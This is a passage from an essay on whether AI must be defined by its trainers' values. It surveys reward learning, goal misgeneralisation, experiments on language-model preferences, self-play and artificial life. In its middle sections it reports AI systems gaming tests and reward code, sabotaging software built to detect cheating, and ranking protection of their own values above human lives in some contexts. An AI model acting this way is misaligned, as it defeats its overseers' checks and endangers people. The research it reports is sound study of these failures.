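Researchers also rank whole methods of machine learning when they decide which deserve attention. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli examine how neural networks with many layers came to dominate the field. Researchers often trace their rise to ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. In 2012 the only such network in the contest had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

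Neural networks had won four other image-recognition contests in the previous year and a half but attracted far less attention. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size was an important reason for the difference. The 2010 contest had 1,000 categories and nearly 1.5 million images, while an older rival had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images. Deep networks usually need a lot of data and computing power, and other methods often do better with less. Researchers who treated ImageNet as decisive were in effect agreeing to compare methods under the conditions that suited deep networks best.

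Dotan and Milli argue that this choice had political consequences, because it favoured organisations that could afford expensive hardware and large collections of data, and encouraged them to gather information about people. Most researchers may have chosen ImageNet simply because they wanted fewer errors, not for political reasons. But even accuracy can conflict with other values. In the United States, a lender can't refuse people loans because they are single, even if the data show that single people are less likely to repay. A model that used marital status might have a lower loss than other models and still be unlawful for a lender to use.

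*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines what researchers say they value. It covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and identifies 59 values from more than 3,500 labelled sentences. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 32 papers mentioned a need in society that the work might meet, and only two mentioned a possible harm.

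Birhane and colleagues define a value as any property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. In this broad sense, every field of research has values. They also make the stronger claim that researchers define values such as performance and efficiency in ways that concentrate power. They found that the share of papers with authors from companies rose from 24 to 55 per cent over the decade.

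The readers sometimes disagreed about which values a paper expressed, but they largely agreed about which were most common. The sample also ends just before NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began in 2020 to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the figure for possible harms would probably be different now. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) looks at a wider range of computer science. Its ten common values include performance and novelty, but also usability, effects on society, and a group covering fairness, privacy and ethics.

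These studies show that researchers' values affect which methods and objectives become popular. They don't show that a particular objective contains a moral judgement.

### "Value" as a forecast of reward

Many reinforcement-learning programs use a "value function", and some people see a value judgement in the term itself. Roff quotes the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which "action choices are made based on value judgments". An engineer can object that these values are only numbers that forecast reward.

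Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and each additional step before the reward reduces the reward's present value by a tenth. A square one step from the door then has a value of 1, a square two steps away has a value of 0.9, and a square three steps away has a value of 0.81. Nobody had to judge how good each square is. The values would be the same whether the robot was delivering medicine or stolen goods.

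If "better" means "more worth having", this objection defeats the second premise of the argument from training, that a loss ranks states as better or worse. It doesn't affect the fourth premise, which is about the person who chose the ranking. Roff points out that the goal in reinforcement learning is normally outside the program, and the program can't change it. Someone put the reward at the door, probably because they wanted the robot to go there.

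### Objectives in the law

Lawmakers have had to decide whether a definition of AI should mention the person who sets the system's objectives. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced this phrase with "for explicit or implicit objectives".

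The OECD explained its new wording by saying that people don't always state a system's objectives directly. A developer may write an explicit objective, such as winning a game. But a driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights without any statement that the aim is to avoid accidents, and a language model may acquire an objective from the text it learns to imitate. Other objectives aren't fully known in advance, as when a recommendation system gradually learns what a user likes. People are still involved in most of these cases, since they write the rules and select the training data. The new wording only removes the requirement that they define the objective.

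The European Union made the same change. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 referred to "human-defined objectives", while the final 2024 version refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". Under the Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 describe explicit objectives as goals the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function to minimise or a reward to maximise. Implicit objectives are goals one can infer from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its surroundings. In the guidelines' example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work.

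On this reading, a company couldn't avoid the Act just by showing that nobody had defined its system's objective. It would have a better chance if it showed that the system didn't infer how to produce its outputs, because the guidelines treat such inference as essential to the definition. The definition also doesn't require anyone to approve of the objective, so a program that learns to write fraudulent emails can be an AI system.

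## Whether a trained model takes on the ranking it was trained with

European law allows for an AI system to have objectives that people can only infer from its behaviour, so a system's objective may differ from the rule its developer used in training. The argument from training therefore has to connect the developer's ranking to its claim about the model. The simplest connection is that the model adopts the ranking as its own goal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* makes this connection through its terminology, using the "values" of an AI system to mean its objective functions. If the model does adopt the ranking, measuring how well it reaches its own goals also measures how well it satisfies its trainer.

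### Two accounts of what reward does

On one account, training is a kind of selection. Each step keeps changes that raise the reward, so after many steps the model should be good at getting reward. A habit that earns reward in some situations will fail in others, and training will weaken it. As the training tasks become more varied, fewer such habits remain, until the most reliable way to score well is to pursue what the objective rewards.

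Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects this account in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward is a signal that changes a model's parameters, and that the model need not represent the signal or want it. The arithmetic of a simple method shows what he means. Suppose that a game-playing program goes right with probability p, which depends on a single weight w through p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−w). When the program goes right and receives a reward, the method updates the weight:

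new w = old w + learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 10, w rises to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. A second reward raises p to about 0.71. A reward of 0 would have left w and p unchanged. The reward appears only as a multiplier in the update, and the program never receives it as an input. If the developer stops training and removes the reward, the program will still go right about 71 per cent of the time.

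Turner describes a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising a can and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none about buttons. He also thinks the reasoning behind the selection account would lead to false conclusions elsewhere. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people care about food, friends and love more than about having as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, training favours a robot that seeks red things just as much as one that seeks reward.

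Turner's argument also affects the premise that a loss ranks states. He regards reward functions in realistic settings as schedules for strengthening some computations over others, and denies that they express how good outcomes are. Even so, the numbers these functions assign rank outputs.

Critics say that Turner's claim covers too few systems. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest cases are programs that plan by predicting how much reward each action will bring and choosing the action with the most. AIXI works this way, and Turner agrees that it maximises reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust a model's tendencies directly, without planning of this kind. Developers commonly use such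 methods on language models.

The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, so a test has to make the model choose between completing the task and getting the reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show which account is right, because a model that copies a hidden answer may be trying to get a high score, or it may have learned that this is how to complete a programming task. A statement like "I should do this to get more reward" isn't conclusive either, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

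Anthropic came closer to a suitable test in 2024, when it trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general desire for reward, but the model may still have sought reward in less drastic ways. Turner now thinks such a desire is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system would have no concept of reward early in training, but a language model has already learned about it from text, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

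### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this question appears in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but appeared to pursue something other than what its trainers had rewarded.

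An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so a raw success rate can mislead. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at staying alive. In one level it kept jumping on the spot, with the coin just to its left.

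Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall beside the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the program had a second part, called the critic, which forecast future reward. Its forecasts were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall. This makes it hard to say that the program had taken on its trainers' ranking, or even that it had a single ranking of its own.

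The selection account can explain this. In 100 levels with the coin at the end, "go right" and "get the coin" both earn 1,000 points, so the reward favours neither. If two of the levels have the coin elsewhere, going right may earn only 980. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, which produced an agent that could find coins anywhere. Reward can therefore shape a goal quite precisely, but only where the training situations distinguish that goal from the alternatives.

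Sometimes the trainers' ranking doesn't settle which of two outcomes is better. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When they then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests. This was a mistake only if they wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training reward was the same in either case.

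These experiments measure goals in the behavioural sense that Sutton takes from William James, since the agents varied their route to reach the same end. They can't show whether an agent would seek reward for its own sake. The CoinRun agent, for example, saw only the screen, which didn't display the reward separately from the coin.

### Whether language models have preferences

A language model can answer questions about what it prefers, which makes its goals seem easier to study. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome they would prefer. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to allow for a bias towards the first or second option.

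They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. In their formula, each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², and Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

If x averages 2 and y averages 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Such scores can fit the choices well only if the choices are mostly consistent. A model that preferred a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot would have preferences that form a cycle. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The fit improved as models became larger.

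Some of the resulting rankings are alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Its developers probably did not intend this ranking. More capable models also had more similar scores, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much of the same text. If so, a model can acquire a consistent ranking that nobody put in its objective.

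These results show that the models tend to choose consistently between descriptions. To find out whether the scores also guide behaviour, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. But they were still only answering questions, and a person may say she would save the Rembrandt without being willing to enter a burning building to do it.

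Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for what they say they prefer. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. A panel of three other models compared the entries without seeing what the prompt had promised.

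The panel was just as likely to prefer the entry written for the low-ranked outcome. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, so the judges were able to detect a difference:

| What the first prompt had and the second did not | How often judges preferred the first entry | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
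| An instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

Even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than when there was no prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate it in other situations.

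That conclusion is reasonable for effort, but preferences can show in other ways. A good surgeon operates as carefully on a stranger as on a friend, and we don't infer that she has no preference between them. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The drop in quality when the prize was harmful suggests that consequences sometimes affect the models' work, although the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Their sample also didn't include the most advanced models.

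A different criticism concerns whether a model's ranking is stable across contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest rate of exchange was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, the price of a human life implied by the models' choices could nearly double.

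When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts, which included news articles. Whether Claude puts its own values above human life therefore depends on what it is writing.

People's choices depend on context too, so such changes don't prove that a model has no preferences. The changes may also reflect the model's guesses about what a teacher or a Reddit reader expects, so the results may partly measure how it speaks in different roles. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. It seems safest to credit these models with a few broad dispositions, such as preferring that people live, and to treat the finer rankings as specific to a model in a particular context.

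### Values expressed in conversation

Anthropic has studied what its models say outside tests. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required interpretation more than facts. Another copy of Claude labelled the values in each answer. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

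The study found 3,307 different values, but a few were much more common than the rest. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9 per cent and "transparency" in 17.4 per cent. Many others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often when people asked for advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3 per cent of conversations, mostly when the user seemed to be asking for something Anthropic's rules forbid.

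Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that appears to influence an answer. They say they judge this from the answers alone and make no claims about the model's internals. Their study therefore measures how a model talks and, since advice involves choosing what to recommend, its disposition to give certain kinds of advice. A model could recommend healthy boundaries thousands of times without having any goal concerning them.

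The results support part of the argument from training. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the common labels fit under these headings. The trainer's ranking has evidently influenced what Claude says, but this is not enough to show that Claude has adopted the ranking as a goal, as the argument requires.

### When flawed solutions earn a reward

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that training a model with an objective that rewards cheating on programming tests can affect much more than how it behaves on those tests. They taught a model about ways to cheat, such as making a program stop early so that the testing software reports a success, and then trained it on real programming tasks where these tricks worked.

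The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations its training had not covered. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts, although nobody had rewarded sabotage. In another version of the experiment, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

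The same trick earned the same reward in both versions, but what the model carried over to other tasks depended on what the cheating meant in context, much as a child who bluffs in a card game learns something different from one who lies to a teacher. This is hard to explain if a model just absorbs the ranking in its objective. It fits better with Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on which computations produced the rewarded behaviour.

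Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier in 2025 by training on examples instead of rewards. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious or disturbing answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. It didn't do so when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

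Betley's questions mainly measured how the model talks, because the model wrote that humans should be enslaved but did not act on it. In MacDiarmid's experiment, the model sabotaged code, which is an action and so is evidence of a disposition to do harm. Neither experiment establishes that the model has a lasting goal. To establish that, we would want to see the model pursue the same end by different means after its first attempt failed, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran around obstacles.

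### What this means for a definition

Suppose a CoinRun agent reaches the right-hand end in 95 of 100 test levels and touches the coin in 55. It succeeds 55 per cent of the time by its trainers' ranking and 95 per cent of the time by its own apparent goal of going right. The 95 per cent figure would be the same if the trainers had not cared about coins and had put one at the end of each level by accident.

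A definition that measures a system's skill at achieving its own goals therefore doesn't include the trainer's ranking, even though the trainer's values help explain how the system came to have those goals.

The definition is harder to apply to a language model. The CoinRun agent had one fairly clear goal, at least in the part of it that acted, while the studies of preferences found broad dispositions whose details change with the task. A tester may therefore find no stable goal to measure the model's skill against. In practice, testers usually give a language model a goal and see how well the model reaches it. They may choose that goal for any reason, so again it doesn't depend on the ranking used in training.

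A defender of the argument from training can reply that this concerns only the model's aims, and that the ranking also shaped its abilities. The CoinRun agent can jump over lava because doing so brought it closer to a coin during training. The agent that jumped on the spot had probably never needed to turn back, since its coins were always on the right. Similarly, a language model trained mostly on English text will be worse at Welsh, whatever its goals are.

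This reply is correct about the causes of ability, but the definition can leave those causes out, as with a greyhound's speed. The tester, not the trainer, still has to decide how much each ability counts when comparing the CoinRun agent with one that is good at going left and bad at jumping.

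## Whether intelligence can arise without a ranked objective

A trainer's ranking helps to produce a model's abilities even if the model doesn't adopt that ranking as a goal. Some people conclude that intelligence can arise only where somebody has already ranked some states above others. One counterexample would refute this, and the candidates range from programs that learn without human examples to natural selection. They differ in how much of the ranking they remove.

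### Learning without human examples

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The program uses both to search possible continuations before it moves. When the game ends, a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training then brings the forecasts closer to the actual score and the move probabilities closer to what the search favoured.

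In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero also discovered the 12 openings that human players use most, although nobody had shown it a human game. It still needed a ranking of results. If Silver and colleagues had swapped the scores for winning and losing, the same procedure would have trained it to get itself checkmated. The ranking came from the rules of chess, and nobody had to think that checkmate was good in itself.

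AlphaZero's developers still chose the games. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model set and solve its own problems. Each problem involves a program, its input and its output, and the model must work out one of these from information about the others. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For setting a problem, it gets 1 minus its success rate on that problem, or nothing if its attempts all succeed or all fail. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for one it solves in six. This favours problems that are hard for the model but not impossible.

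A seven-billion-parameter model specialised in code improved its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, even though it had practised only on programming problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on about 57,000 selected examples.

The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code. Related methods also use outside data to varying degrees, according to *SPADE* (2026). The rewards still rank correct answers above incorrect ones, as they do in other training where a program can check the answers.

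In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text too. They started with two networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. The other, the learner, practises predicting the next byte of the programs' output. The more computing power the self-play used, the better the learner predicted text, images, speech and DNA in later tests, although neither network had trained on any such data.

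They still needed a rule for rewarding the generator. They first considered rewarding strings that were hard to predict, but a program can make a string harder to predict by adding random bytes. After trying several alternatives on a small scale, they chose to reward strings that change the learner's weights in line with its recent progress. They also used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The learner improved much more slowly when they drew programs from a fixed distribution instead of training a generator with this reward. No person ranked the strings, and it is hard to imagine anyone caring which was better, but people chose the rule that ranked them because it worked.

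### Rewarding an agent for having options

A designer can also reward an agent for the position it is in, without naming any task. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation. One version is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. This is the most information, in bits, that the agent could send to its own future sensors through its choice of actions.

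Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west. In the middle of an empty room, the four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment one step ahead is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the robot where it is, so there are only three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In a locked cupboard, every move has the same outcome, so its empowerment is zero. It is also zero on ice so slippery that the robot slides in a random direction whichever move it chooses.

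A robot built to increase its empowerment would move from the corner of a room to the middle. It wouldn't have to go anywhere after that, because empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it actually does, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) emphasises.

Empowerment ranks the middle of the room above the corner and the corner above the cupboard, so it is still a ranked objective. The ranking depends little on what people want, since nobody needs a robot in the middle of an empty room. But Klyubin and colleagues chose the measure, and anyone who uses it has to choose how many steps to look ahead and which sensor readings count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. If the robot can press a light switch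 in the cupboard, its empowerment there is still zero if it senses only its position, but 1 bit if it also senses light.

### Searching for novelty

Empowerment always ranks the same states in the same order. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried a method in which the order keeps changing. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method is to breed from networks whose robots finish closest to the goal. This fails if a dead end runs close to the goal, because robots stuck there score better than robots that have started on the right route. Lehman and Stanley instead bred from networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished, a method they called novelty search. A robot that stops where many others have stopped gets a low score, even if it is close to the goal.

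They compared the two methods with random selection in two mazes. They also removed two outer walls from the harder maze, so that robots could wander out of it:

| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | Runs solved by rewarding novelty | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

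In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed 56,334. Both methods failed in the open maze. There was always somewhere new to stop outside the walls, so a robot could score well for novelty without learning anything about mazes.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. Novelty search rewarded the robot for falling over in new ways until the easy ways of falling were used up. The controllers evolved with novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for controllers selected for distance.

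Novelty search gives every robot a score, so in that sense it has an objective. But a place scores well when the first robot stops there and badly once several others have. The search therefore doesn't move towards a state that someone ranked above the others in advance, which counts against the view that a search must do so.

Novelty search still reflects a human aim, though. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". They compared robots by where they finished because the task was to reach a certain place, and they gave the robots sensors that pointed towards the goal. When they compared robots only by distance from the goal, treating all places at the same distance as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. But success didn't depend on one exact measure, since recording 200 positions along each robot's route worked about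 as well as recording only the last.

The networks also showed only modest intelligence, since each had to find its way through just one maze. Lehman and Stanley point out that the search could continue long after a robot had reached the goal, but that it would produce robots that stop in slightly different places, which people would find underwhelming.

### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used no fitness function, the score that decides which programs reproduce in ordinary artificial evolution. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. The instructions could copy or change bytes anywhere in the joined pair, so a program could rewrite its partner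 or itself.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Such a program can overwrite its partner with a copy of itself, and both copies can then overwrite other partners. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutations. But they never saw one in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and they suspect that such programs are too long to arise easily.

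Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite one another. A later study with two of the same researchers disagrees. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds the first self-copying program before it has spread. They compared the soup with programs that they simply drew at random:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before one copied itself |
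|---|---|
| The soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with useful ones made more likely | 94,000 |

A self-copying program can therefore turn up by luck, without any interaction. It needs the other programs only to spread.

A program that only copies itself is far from intelligent. It does the same thing whatever the situation, so it would score poorly in almost any environment that rewarded something else. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found that self-copying can even interfere with other abilities. They tested whether 32-byte programs could calculate polynomials such as x² + 1. The first successful self-copiers used all their bytes for copying, and as they spread, the population solved fewer problems. More compact self-copiers later took over, which left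 bytes free for arithmetic, and programs then evolved that could both copy themselves and calculate.

But Cicala and colleagues ranked the programs' answers. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was always allowed to interact, apart from an optional penalty for slowness, while one that failed was allowed to interact only 30 per cent of the time. The arithmetic therefore arose in a soup that favoured correct answers, although copying had arisen without a ranking. Neither experiment produced anything that most people would call intelligent.

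### Natural selection

Natural selection produced intelligence, and as far as biologists can tell, it did so without anyone ranking the outcomes. Biologists do call some organisms fitter than others, which can sound like a ranking that guides the process.

Suppose green and brown beetles live on brown soil, where birds find the green ones more easily. In each generation, a brown beetle leaves 1.1 surviving offspring on average and a green one leaves 0.9. If there are 100 of each at first, there will be about 259 brown beetles and 35 green ones after ten generations. A biologist who counts them can say that the brown beetles were fitter, but she is describing what happened. The birds would go on eating the green beetles if she lost her notebook, whereas training a model stops if an engineer deletes the calculation of the gradients.

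The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed in 1979 that fitness is the number of offspring an organism tends to leave, rather than just the number it actually leaves. On this view, a brown beetle that dies in a flood before breeding may still have been fitter than a green one that survived. Biologists can use this tendency to predict which beetles will become more common, but it is a fact about beetles, birds and soil that existed before anyone studied it.

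Human intelligence is therefore a counterexample to the claim that someone must value certain states before intelligence can arise, unless a creator guided evolution. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that an intelligent being must rank states for itself. For example, a child who burns her hand on a stove avoids it afterwards because burning hurts. Natural selection produced pain and hunger along with the ability to learn from them, and if living things have norms of their own, some of those norms may have come from this process.

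### The experimenter's choices

One objection to the computer experiments is that the researchers' design choices bring back the objective they claim to have left out. They choose the programming language or the measure of novelty, and they decide which runs to report. Someone who tried a hundred languages and reported only the one in which programs copied themselves would have selected for copying, just as if she had written a fitness function that rewarded it.

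Knierim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much such choices can contribute. When all bytes are equally likely, about one random program in 29 million copies itself. If self-copying is treated as the target, that is about 25 bits in Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. Making useful bytes more likely raises the share to one in 94,000, or about 16.5 bits. The researchers' choice of byte probabilities therefore supplied roughly a third of the 25 bits, and the rest was left to chance. This contribution is hardly surprising, since the researchers had set out to find self-copying programs.

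Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported the 60 per cent of runs in which nothing took over, as well as the failure in SUBLEQ. Choosing what to study is also different from ranking what happens in the study, just as a chemist who mixes two liquids because she hopes for an explosion doesn't reward the molecules for exploding.

The objection doesn't apply to natural selection, which had no experimenter. But our sample is biased, because people can ask where intelligence came from only on a planet where it evolved. Our existence shows that natural selection can produce intelligence, but not how often it does.

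A different objection is that we call the products of evolution intelligent by our own standards. We do, but those standards concern how we recognise intelligence, not how it arose. Jumping spiders, for instance, were planning routes to their prey long before anyone discovered that they could.

Still, the objection limits what we can conclude from natural selection, which refutes a claim about the origin of intelligence but doesn't give us a value-free definition of it. Dandelions evolved without help from gardeners, yet calling them weeds is a value judgment. If "intelligent" works like "weed", evolution could have produced intelligent animals without anyone's values, and we would still need values to say which animals they were.

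### From how a thing is made to what it is

One of the two steps in the argument from training is to generalize from today's models to every possible AI. That step is doubtful because the skill of programs such as Deep Blue came largely from rules and features that people wrote into them.

The definition of a thing need not include how it was made. Factories make diamonds because people want jewellery and cutting tools, while natural diamonds formed underground without anyone wanting them. Both are defined as carbon atoms in a certain crystal structure. Similarly, if people and trained networks can both be intelligent, a definition of intelligence that covers both can't require that someone trained them.

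One could answer that a machine's intelligence is different from a person's, and that training is essential to it. Imagine that a faulty computer filled its memory with random numbers, and that by coincidence they were exactly the weights of a trained language model. The two models would answer every question in the same way. If training were essential, only the trained one would be intelligent, yet no test could tell them apart. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. He denied that this "Swampman" would have thoughts, because it had never learned what words refer to. Those who agree with him could say the same about the accidental model. But it would then be missing a past connection with the world, and it isn't clear why that past would have to include someone's judgement about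 what was good.

### Artefacts and their makers' purposes

The best case for including the maker's values is that artefacts, unlike diamonds, are defined by their purpose. A sundial and a digital watch share no mechanism or material, but we call both clocks because people made them to tell the time. Purpose also explains why a broken clock is still a clock, and why a tree isn't one even if someone can tell the time from its shadow. The philosopher Amie Thomasson argues, for instance, that something is a chair only if its maker intended to make a chair and largely succeeded.

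Artificial intelligence is an artefact, since "artificial" means made by people. If AI is like a clock, we can't say what it is without saying what people make it for. People make it to do things they think are worth doing. On this view, the definition of AI includes its makers' values, unlike the definition of a diamond.

This argument is better than the one from training because it would apply equally to Deep Blue and to a model that learned by self-play. It depends on the purpose for which people made a system, not on the loss they used. But a purpose is a fact about the maker, so a definition of AI that mentioned makers' purposes would refer to human judgements and would therefore be anthropocentric. A person could still apply that definition without judging those purposes to be good.

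Intended purpose is also a poor standard for judging the intelligence of some AI systems. A developer may train a language model to predict text and discover only later that it can translate. Judging the model only by its original purpose would leave out its ability to translate. And if an intelligent program ever arose by accident from random bytes, it would have no intended purpose to judge it by.

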